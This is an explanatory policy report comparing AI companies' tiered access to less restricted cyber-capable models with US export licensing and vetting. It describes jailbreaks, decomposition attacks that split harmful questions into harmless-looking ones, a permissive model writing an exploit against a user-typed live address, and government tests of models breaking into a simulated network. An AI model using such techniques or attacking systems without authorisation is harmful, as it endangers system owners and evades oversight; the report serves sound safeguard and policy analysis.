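# Tiered access to less restricted AI models: what export licensing shows about exemptions for trusted users

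## Dual-use requests, AI safeguards and export licences

Tiered access to AI models gives people who prove their identity and purpose a version of a model that refuses fewer requests than the public one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both run such schemes, mainly for people who work in computer security. The schemes are new; OpenAI started its own in February 2026. Governments have made similar decisions for decades through export licensing, in which officials let a useful but dangerous item go to a foreign buyer whom they judge safe. Export licensing has a long record of audits, prosecutions and failures.

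### The dual-use dilemma

Security testers often need to prove that a known software flaw can let an attacker in. To do this, they write the same program an intruder would need, called an exploit, which uses the flaw to break in. They then run it on a system they have permission to attack. Hired testers do this routinely, and it is one way a company learns whether its repair worked.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how GPT‑5.5 answered an identically worded dual-use request from an ordinary user and from a user OpenAI had vetted. The request concerned a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw had become public the previous December. For the ordinary user, the model either flagged the chat as a possible security risk or declined to write the exploit, and offered harmless substitutes such as a script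 that looks for affected versions. For the vetted user, it built a deliberately vulnerable server, wrote the attack code and documented both.

Requests of this sort, and much simpler ones, are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "Find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to patch the code or to attack it. Anthropic classes exploit development and penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems) as high-risk dual use, and offers a question to separate legitimate work from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The text of a request is poor evidence of who is doing the work or whether they are authorised to do it.

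*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes the problem that dual-use requests create for a provider. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants to alter the virus so that antibodies miss it. A provider that sees only the question has to give both of them the same response. If it refuses, it turns away the researcher (an over-refusal); if it answers, it helps the attacker (an under-refusal). Analysing the question more closely does not solve this, because both people may type exactly the same thing. Users can explain why they are asking, but an attacker can invent an explanation.

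Under-refusals do more harm than they seem to, because an attacker can break one plainly harmful question into a series of harmless-looking ones and combine the answers. Wybitul calls this a decomposition attack.

Providers respond by refusing more than they would like. Anthropic keeps what it calls a "safety margin", blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, than for earlier models. It says it still blocks a large fraction of requests in a category it does not consider highly concerning, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Many of the people this hinders are doing defensive work.

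Wybitul proposes unlocking sensitive topics for users who supply evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check or a biosafety certificate. The argument is stronger if providers ask for proof only where they would otherwise have refused, because legitimate users lose nothing. They can accept the refusal, as they do now, or go through verification. Also requiring proof for questions that models currently answer freely would make decomposition attacks harder but inconvenience honest users. For pathogen biology, Wybitul thinks the inconvenience is small, and estimates that even a crude rule covering every pathogen-related question would affect 0.85% of queries.

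This proposal has not been tested experimentally. It would keep safety intact only if verification were strict enough to keep out nearly everyone with bad intentions. Experience with export licensing can help answer whether vetting can do that, and whether it can keep doing so after an applicant has been let in.

### Safeguards, and exemptions from them

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main kinds as part of the approach taken by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

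Some safeguards work on the model itself. In safety training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Users can get past these refusals with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that evades its safeguards, for example by surrounding the request with an invented innocent context. Developers would also like to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, which is called unlearning. Shah and colleagues call this technically elusive so far, and warn that it may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Unlearning also makes exemptions harder to grant, because a provider cannot switch deleted knowledge back on for a trusted laboratory and would have to keep a second model for that customer. Wybitul points out that a company doing this for every sensitive subject might end up maintaining dozens of variants.

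Other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that appear dangerous. Because it runs separately, a provider can adjust it without retraining the model. Providers also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal, and can restrict a user who repeatedly triggers warnings. They can also limit a dangerous capability to vetted users and purposes.

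A safeguard exemption is permission for a named user or organisation to use a model with some of these safeguards relaxed. An approved user is a person or organisation that has passed the vetting. Approved users receive a less restricted model, which answers requests the public version refuses and may be either a separate model or a setting of the ordinary one. OpenAI and Anthropic both now grade their exemptions in tiers, giving more access to users who provide stronger proof.

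Exempted users always remain subject to some restrictions. OpenAI still blocks credential theft and malware deployment for users it has approved. At every tier, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and any request in which the user states a malicious intent.

### How an export licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on dual-use items. An American firm that wants to sell a radar to an airport operator abroad, for example, first works out how the control list classifies the radar. The destination also matters, since the government might block a sale to an adversary and allow the same sale to an ally, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

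If the sale needs a licence, the firm applies and tells BIS who will end up with the radar (the end user) and how they will use it (the end use). Under the rules in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, officials consider the item, the end use and the reliability of every party to the deal, along with any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a department that doesn't respond in time as having no objection. When the agencies disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees and can reach the President.

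The whole process is limited to 90 days, although certain steps do not count toward the limit. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average.

A licence covers only the items, parties and end uses described in the application. For physical goods, it also caps the quantity and total value. It usually lasts four years, and the holder cannot transfer it to another firm without BIS's written approval. Agencies often attach conditions, which may require the foreign recipient to file reports or keep the technology from employees of certain nationalities. The exporter must tell the other parties about these conditions in writing and is responsible for the proper use of the licence. If the applicant lied or hid a material fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it.

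Officials can also visit the foreign recipient, in what is called an end-use check, either before BIS grants the licence (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). In a pre-licence check, they establish whether the buyer exists and is what the application claims. In a post-shipment verification, they establish whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as the licence allows. The purpose of both is to prevent the diversion or misuse of controlled items, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026).

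Diversion occurs when a licensed item goes to a person or use that the government did not approve. Smugglers commonly arrange it through intermediaries. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS describes it as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

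In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 checks, 54 before licensing and 1,786 after shipment. There were about 30,500 applications, so officials decided nearly every case from documents and intelligence, without anyone visiting the buyer first.

Criminal penalties for export violations can reach 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. BIS can separately impose an administrative fine of $374,474 per violation (as of January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also deny a violator's export privileges, which shuts the violator out of the trade in controlled items because it becomes illegal for other businesses to deal with them in an export.

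### Exports that need no shipment, and shipments that need no licence

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. Because of this rule on "deemed exports", an American laboratory may need a licence before it shows a controlled process to a foreign colleague. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical applicants. The rule does not cover permanent US residents, people with certain protected statuses, or basic research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish.

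Many controlled items are exported without anyone applying for a licence. A licence exception allows certain exports without an individual licence if they meet set conditions. One exception covers low-value shipments to a list of countries. No official reviews the transaction in advance. Under BIS's *License Exceptions*, exporters certify that the conditions are met by using the exception, and must keep records to show it. BIS can suspend or revoke any exception without notice. Under the related Validated End-User (VEU) programme, BIS approves a named foreign facility once, and suppliers may then ship specified goods there without a licence for each order.

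### Licensed goods and hosted models

A safeguard exemption works much like an export licence, since both give a trusted recipient conditional access to a dual-use item. Applicants to Anthropic's programme prove who they are and describe their security work, much as an export licence applicant names an end user and an end use. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug hunting, but serving customers requires a separate application. Giving customers access without that approval is close to diversion, and Anthropic treats it as grounds for removal. The two systems also overlapped directly in the June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5.

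Deemed exports are perhaps the nearest relative, because there, as with a model, the recipient gains know-how and no crate moves.

The main difference is how much control remains after approval. BIS can revoke an export licence at any time, but its power to order a shipment back covers goods still in transit. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can record how people use it and cut off access within moments.

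That advantage is greater with some customers than with others. Anthropic generally requires approved users to let it retain their data, and it can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies. Some customers, though, have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Organisations that already hold a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models may use the programme on those terms for internal work. Anthropic can still withdraw their access, but it has much less information for deciding when to do so. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit the use of permissive models in such cases, particularly where customers reach them through another firm's platform and OpenAI can see less about who they are and what they want. Even after withdrawing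 access, a provider has no more control over output a user has saved, such as a working exploit, than the radar's maker has over a radar that has reached the airport.

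## How providers relax safeguards for approved users

Providers can relax safeguards by loosening the classifiers around a model or by training a second model that refuses less. They can also limit the exemption to requests for which the user turns it on. OpenAI does all three. Anthropic's current programme adjusts the safeguards on its existing models by an amount that depends on the customer's tier.

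### Loosening the classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, and gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Fable 5 gives attackers no such advantage.

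Classifiers account for much of the difference between standard and approved access. The classifiers on Fable 5 allow requests that look clearly benign. They block harmful requests, such as one to chain several exploits together, and ambiguous ones, such as a vulnerability search that might be defensive. They also block requests that are probably harmless but fall within the safety margin. An exemption lets some of these requests through.

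The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, and a user who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only requests that were probably harmless anyway. The margin is smaller for approved users. If the classifiers already allow exploit development, even a small bypass could reach something Anthropic wants to block, so exempted accounts probably depend more on other defences, such as monitoring.

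OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme also gave vetted users of GPT‑5.5 fewer classifier refusals on tasks such as vulnerability triage, malware analysis and patch testing.

### Training a more permissive model

Loosening classifiers does not remove the refusals trained into the model itself, so OpenAI trains a separate model for some approved users. In April 2026 it introduced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) to refuse legitimate security work less often. OpenAI said this version could also analyse compiled software, the form in which most programs reach their users, without the source code. Security staff do this to look for malware and vulnerabilities in programs they did not write.

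GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed in May with a narrower aim. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT‑5.5 on every security test. The company published a comparison in which the user asked each model to use the React exploit to run the command `uname` on a live website. The command only reports a machine's operating system, but anyone who can run it this way has already broken in. Ordinary GPT‑5.5, even with trusted access, declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber wrote a program to probe the site, try the exploit and save the compromised machine's output. It then tested the program on a local practice server and broke in.

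Ordinary GPT‑5.5 already had much of the skill this took, since it had written the exploit for vetted users. The specialised model differed mainly in refusing less often. Refusals and classifiers therefore protect the public from GPT‑5.5, but a jailbreak can defeat them, and gaps in the model's knowledge add hardly any protection.

Separate models also need upkeep. OpenAI has since added GPT‑5.6 Cyber and GPT‑6 Cyber, and now offers GPT‑5.5‑Cyber only to customers who already had it. It will remove GPT‑5.5‑Cyber from its API, the interface other software uses to access its models, in February 2027.

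A newer technique may reduce the need for variants. OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Astra, one of its strongest general models, so that the company can make refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI says the model refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from those users. The technique tightens safeguards for flagged users rather than relaxing them for approved ones, and it works within a single model. Astra is also harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for prohibited cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%.

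### Turning the exemption on

After OpenAI grants approval, an administrator must still enable the exemption for particular staff or projects. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, must then turn on a switch, which is off by default, before making a request. Developers who use the API can set an equivalent field in the request. The switch affects only the safeguards. Under the current terms, turning it on does not move the user to a specialised model.

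On Anthropic's business platforms, an administrator assigns the exemption to a staff role or to any workspace except the default one. On individual and Team plans, the exemption starts automatically, and on a Team plan it covers every user, including people who do no security work.

OpenAI's switch is the narrower arrangement, because an engineer's ordinary coding stays under standard safeguards until the engineer uses the switch. This should reduce accidental misuse, such as an AI agent attacking a system during a coding task. It does much less to stop an approved user with bad intentions, because that user controls the switch.

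### What stays blocked

At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage and election interference. The exemption covers only cybersecurity. Safeguards in other fields stay the same, so a hospital's security team with the highest tier of access would get no extra help with pathogens.

OpenAI's list for trusted access in May 2026 also included stealth, persistence (keeping a foothold in a system after breaking in) and the exploitation of other people's systems. Under its current terms, some safeguards can block a request even in the highest tier.

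Some of these prohibitions are much easier to enforce than others. A classifier can recognise a request to wipe ten thousand computers, but it cannot determine who owns a site from its web address. In OpenAI's example, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber wrote an attack on a live address that the user had simply typed in. Anthropic's ban on requests with a stated malicious intent applies only when users state that intent. Both companies depend heavily on customers' promises to follow the rules on ownership and authorisation, much as a licensing officer depends on a buyer's statement of end use.

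### From invited partners to published tiers

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which it called its most cyber-capable reasoning model to date. OpenAI said it introduced the scheme because its restrictions had hindered good-faith security work and because it wanted defenders to have strong models before many cyber-capable models became widely available. It expected that to happen soon, including with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Security teams that needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

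Anthropic first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a chosen group of partners. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software with partners that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. The model's cyber abilities had prompted the project. About 50 partners used the model to scan their own code and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

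A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI said it was expanding its own scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding tiers, the highest of which gives access to GPT‑5.4‑Cyber. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, saw this as OpenAI's answer to Mythos and found the announcement "difficult to follow".

Both companies have since published fuller terms. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models until October 2026, when it changed to three tiers. Anthropic said Glasswing's members would move into the highest. OpenAI's scheme is now part of Daybreak, a group of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

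| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for | Models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onward |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers do offensive work | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | The same models, with safeguards set for this tier |
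| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | The same models, with safeguards set for this tier |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adults applying as individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, testing of patches | GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT‑5.6 Sol |
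| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organisations; a few individuals have it as an exception | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | All of the above, plus GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑5.6 Cyber; GPT‑6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Anthropic's tiers all include Mythos but differ in the work they allow. Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to about 50 partners. Eight months later, an individual researcher on an ordinary paid plan can apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work.

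OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models they cover. A customer needs Red to get relaxed safeguards on GPT‑6.2 Astra, the newest of the general models. Blue relaxes safeguards on GPT‑6 Astra only for users in an organisation that also has Red approval. An independent researcher who qualifies for the entry tier at both companies would therefore get an exemption on Anthropic's Mythos models but standard safeguards on OpenAI's strongest ones.

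In either scheme, approval covers a whole kind of work, which makes it broader than an individual export licence.

Google is a founding partner of Anthropic's Glasswing, and customers can use all three tiers through Google's cloud.

### What the models can do with safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured what two of these models, both from OpenAI, can do with their cyber safeguards disabled. It reported their attacks on a simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026.

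The previous milestone in AISI's tests came in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The Zero Energy simulation is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research parts each have their own system of Windows accounts, and the defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. Earlier simulations contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI deliberately left none in this one.

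Each model began on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. AISI told the model to take control of the Windows systems in the research section by recovering the administrator's password hash, and gave it no further guidance, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

GPT‑6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT‑6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT‑6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT‑6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both models devised experiments to test their ideas about the defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.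 AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the "Critical" threshold on its scale of cyber capability.

Several conditions made the intrusion easier for the models. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one that shields stored login secrets, because they worked badly inside the simulation. The software also lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services. The 100% success rate in this test does not show that the models could break into any well-run company.

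Zorz reports that AISI also thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on its result.

Even Daybreak Red leaves some safeguards in place, so the test doesn't measure how far an approved customer would get. The median success cost $168, which would deter very few attackers. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the remaining safeguards and on which customers the provider approves.

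### Designs from researchers

Wybitul proposes building credential checks into the safety system so that verified users can get answers on sensitive topics. The provider first works with experts to divide a field into content categories, then decides what proof each requires. In pathogen biology, anyone could ask about basic facts. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, the system identifies its category and checks the user's credentials. If they are insufficient, the system refuses and tells the user what proof is missing. If the classification is also uncertain, it instead gives the answer but keeps closer records and may send the answer for further review.

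The categories have to be fine-grained. Growing a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and using special equipment, and Wybitul proposes that experts weigh the harmless and harmful uses of each step separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent, since it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Some dangerous projects may consist entirely of steps that legitimate researchers also need, and the method would be less useful for those.

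Wybitul considers three ways to recognise a category. Classifiers are the most practical, but they are often weaker than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit this. Separate models would resist attack best, because the public model would lack the restricted knowledge. The third option is a single model with removable expert modules, each holding the knowledge of one restricted field. An attacker who avoided detection by keeping a module inactive would also lose access to its knowledge. No one had tested this design when Wybitul proposed it.

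OpenAI and Anthropic use a coarser form of the classifier version. They verify a customer once and relax safeguards for a whole class of security work, without requiring a separate credential for each topic. OpenAI also adopted the proposal's idea of telling refused users how to qualify, and GPT‑5.5's warning invited them to join Trusted Access for Cyber. The company's separate Cyber models resemble Wybitul's most secure option but lack its main advantage, because the public GPT‑5.5 still has the knowledge, just as Fable 5 has the knowledge of Mythos 5.

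Other researchers begin with what defenders need. They propose "differential access", in which a developer would decide how openly to release a model based on how dangerous it is and who needs it. The developer would promote low-risk tools widely, vet users of riskier ones, and by default limit the most dangerous to a few capable defenders. Vetting can exclude small organisations that badly need help, so the researchers also recommend money, technical support and early access for the firms that protect them. For the strongest models, a developer or government could run security tests for others and share only the results.

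Providers already do much of this. Glasswing began close to denial by default, with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's current tiers are a form of managed access. Anthropic also approves some security firms to run Claude on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer receives finished work and never prompts the model. OpenAI's API credits are a modest form of active support.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes moving decisions about access from developers to regulators or an independent standards body. It describes a tier of openly available models for learning, a middle tier for research and development, and a frontier tier open only to vetted organisations. A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide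 the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the open tier by labelling it educational.

In the model's mathematical form, X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously), and it must not exceed a limit B. B never rises as capability, autonomy or stakes increase, and never falls as the evidence of safety improves. At a maximum permitted capability, B reaches zero and no one should build the system. Toh and Jain do not say how quickly B should fall, so regulators would have to choose the actual limits.

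Under this scheme, models like GPT‑6.2 Astra would almost certainly belong in the frontier tier. Autonomy alone would suggest this, since Toh and Jain place a system in a higher tier if it can act for long periods with delegated authority, and Astra worked for a median of 15 hours from a single instruction. Current practice is looser. OpenAI and Anthropic offer frontier models to the public with safeguards on and use their tiers to decide which users can have those safeguards relaxed. They also set the tiers themselves, although Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier with the US government.

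Giving regulators control would add an independent check that developers' own tiers lack, but it would require capable institutions and reliable tests. Toh and Jain accept that regulatory control would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands. They also expect some models to leak and some developers to publish theirs regardless, so even a well-run system would only make the uncontrolled spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

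## Vetting the applicants

Applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program use an online portal, where they first choose to verify as an individual or an organisation. An individual can get only Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers. An organisation sends one application through an administrator. Approval applies only to the account used to apply, so a researcher's exemption on a personal account does not carry over to a work account.

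### From identity check to decision

Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses, handles the first step. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, student cards and driving licences stored on a phone are not accepted. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anyone who fails can try again, and a better photo or a different document usually solves the problem.

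The applicant then describes their security work and how they will use Claude. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German security blogger van de Meer (2026) recounts applying in September, ten days before the programme changed to three tiers. A classifier had interrupted a coding session in which van de Meer planned no obviously offensive work. Besides the identity check, van de Meer had to answer a few questions about the intended work and provide some publicly checkable evidence, in this case the blog itself and some public profiles. The application then went to Anthropic's safeguards team for review.

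In rules published in October, Anthropic says it prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The Defense Access checklist, though, includes no proof of past work. Applicants verify their identity, describe what they do, confirm a few security measures and accept the terms. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, describes eligible researchers as those with a record of reported vulnerabilities, so reviewers may look for such a record anyway.

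Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days. BIS averages 62 days for an export licence.

### Evidence for the higher tiers

| Anthropic tier | Evidence the company can check | What the applicant attests | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Photo ID; for organisations, also business registration | Multi-factor login (a second proof besides the password); API keys replaced at least every seven days | Two days |
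| Red Team Access | The same, plus accreditations, certificates, published work or redacted reports | Phishing-resistant login, key replacement, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks on staff | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | The same identity checks, authority to test critical systems, and an account of the work that Red Team Access blocks | Everything attested for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | None |

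To attest is to state formally that something is true, without the provider necessarily checking.

A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one of four proofs in its own name. It can hold a testing accreditation such as CREST, or belong to FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. It can also have authority to assign entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, or a recent credit there for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year and publish information about its testing services. It also needs a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months, and two testers with recognised certificates.

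A company's own red team has to show that the company takes security seriously, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which outside auditors grant for good security management. The team also has to show its skill through certificates, public research or a redacted test report.

Some of these proofs would be much harder for an impostor to get than others. A firm must satisfy an outside assessor to gain accreditation, but a capable attacker could earn a CVE credit by reporting one flaw. Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, so a reviewer can still turn down a firm with weak evidence.

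Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies on its behalf. Red Team Access covers up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. An administrator can add colleagues later without a new application if they belong to the team named in the original one. For these people, Anthropic relies mainly on background checks that the employer says it has done.

Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government. The collaboration predates the tier. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) said the company was working with the government to extend Mythos access to defenders of critical infrastructure who met strict security requirements. Officials may know things a company cannot, such as which firms are fronts for a foreign intelligence service. But Anthropic's published rules do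 not name the agency involved, list its criteria or explain what happens if the two sides disagree, whereas export licensing has published rules on all three points.

### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's process for organisations has similar steps. Under its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the organisation fills in an intake form, and Persona then emails the organisation's contact to request a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks before deciding on Blue (lower-tier) or Red (higher-tier) access.

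OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. These criteria are much vaguer than Anthropic's lists of certificates and registries. OpenAI's last criterion also goes beyond safety, because a harmless applicant might contribute little to anyone else's security. A purchase or contract with OpenAI does not guarantee access.

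Individuals can pass the identity check and still be refused. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher reports passing Persona's check and then repeatedly getting a message that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. The researcher, whom Anthropic had approved at once, suspected a bug, and support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

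Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to game, but it also leaves honest applicants unsure why they were rejected. Anthropic is more open, telling applicants what evidence to provide and letting them reapply with stronger evidence after seven days. This also helps impostors who are willing to keep trying.

OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised and asked their owners to apply again.

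### Proof, promises and intention

The identity check gives a provider fairly good evidence of who is applying, and the registration number shows that the company exists. The provider can also check certificates and accreditations with the organizations that issued them.

Much of the rest depends on the applicant's word. Anthropic cannot easily tell whether a customer ran background checks on its testers or controls the laptops they use. It can enforce some settings on its own platform, and its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the rules on API keys are met. But false answers have consequences, as in export licensing. An organisation's answers and attestations on OpenAI's intake form become part of its contract with the company.

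Providers find it even harder to establish whether a customer is authorised to attack a particular system, because they approve the customer once and the customer may test a different system every week. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its checklist doesn't require them to submit those approvals. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that wider access would need more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

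Even a genuine company registration can mislead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers of computing power ask customers to declare their line of business and intended workloads, then check the answers against official records. The paper notes that a shell company could get past this check, and treats it as one layer of enforcement. Anthropic requires small testing firms to be at least a year old, which makes a front company slower to set up, although a patient group could register one early.

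None of this evidence shows what applicants intend. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "know your customer" checks as verifying a client's "identity and intent", but only verifying identity is realistic. A form about intended use records only what the applicant chose to write. Certificates in offensive security show that someone can break into systems, and a malicious applicant may well have them.

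Identity checks are more useful for making people accountable. Wybitul expects basic checks, which cost under $2 per user, mainly to leave a trail for investigators and deter misuse. Toh and Jain give a similar reason, adding that someone must be able to intervene. Deterrence works best on people who have a career to lose and live in a country whose police can reach them. It does little against a state's hackers or a criminal using someone else's passport.

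Providers can avoid some of the problem by giving customers a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, Anthropic's Enterprise customers have been able to use Claude Security to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive descriptions of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot prompt Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, but it doesn't suit penetration testers, who need the exploit.

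### A worked example with 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for an exemption and 20 of them are malicious. Vetting stops 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. Each year, thieves take over 0.1% of the approved accounts. All five numbers are illustrative assumptions, although the scale is realistic given OpenAI's expansion in April.

Vetting rejects 16 of the 20 malicious applicants and 499 of the 9,980 honest ones. That leaves 9,485 approved accounts, 4 malicious and 9,481 honest. Thieves take over about 9 of the approved accounts in the first year, so malicious users control around 13, most of which were issued to honest applicants.

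In general, let N be the number of applicants, m the number who are malicious, s the share of those that vetting stops, f the share of honest applicants it rejects, and h the yearly rate of hijacking. Then:

- approved accounts: A = m(1 − s) + (N − m)(1 − f)
- accounts in the wrong hands after a year: about m(1 − s) + hA

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, rounded to whole accounts:

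| Assumption | Malicious applicants approved | Accounts hijacked in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| No vetting, everyone approved | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Vetting stops every malicious applicant | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Vetting stops half of them | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 200 malicious applicants | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| Hijacking rate of 0.01% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Hijacking rate of 1% | 4 | 95 | 99 |
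| 20 users behind each approval, each with a login | 4 | 190 | 194 |

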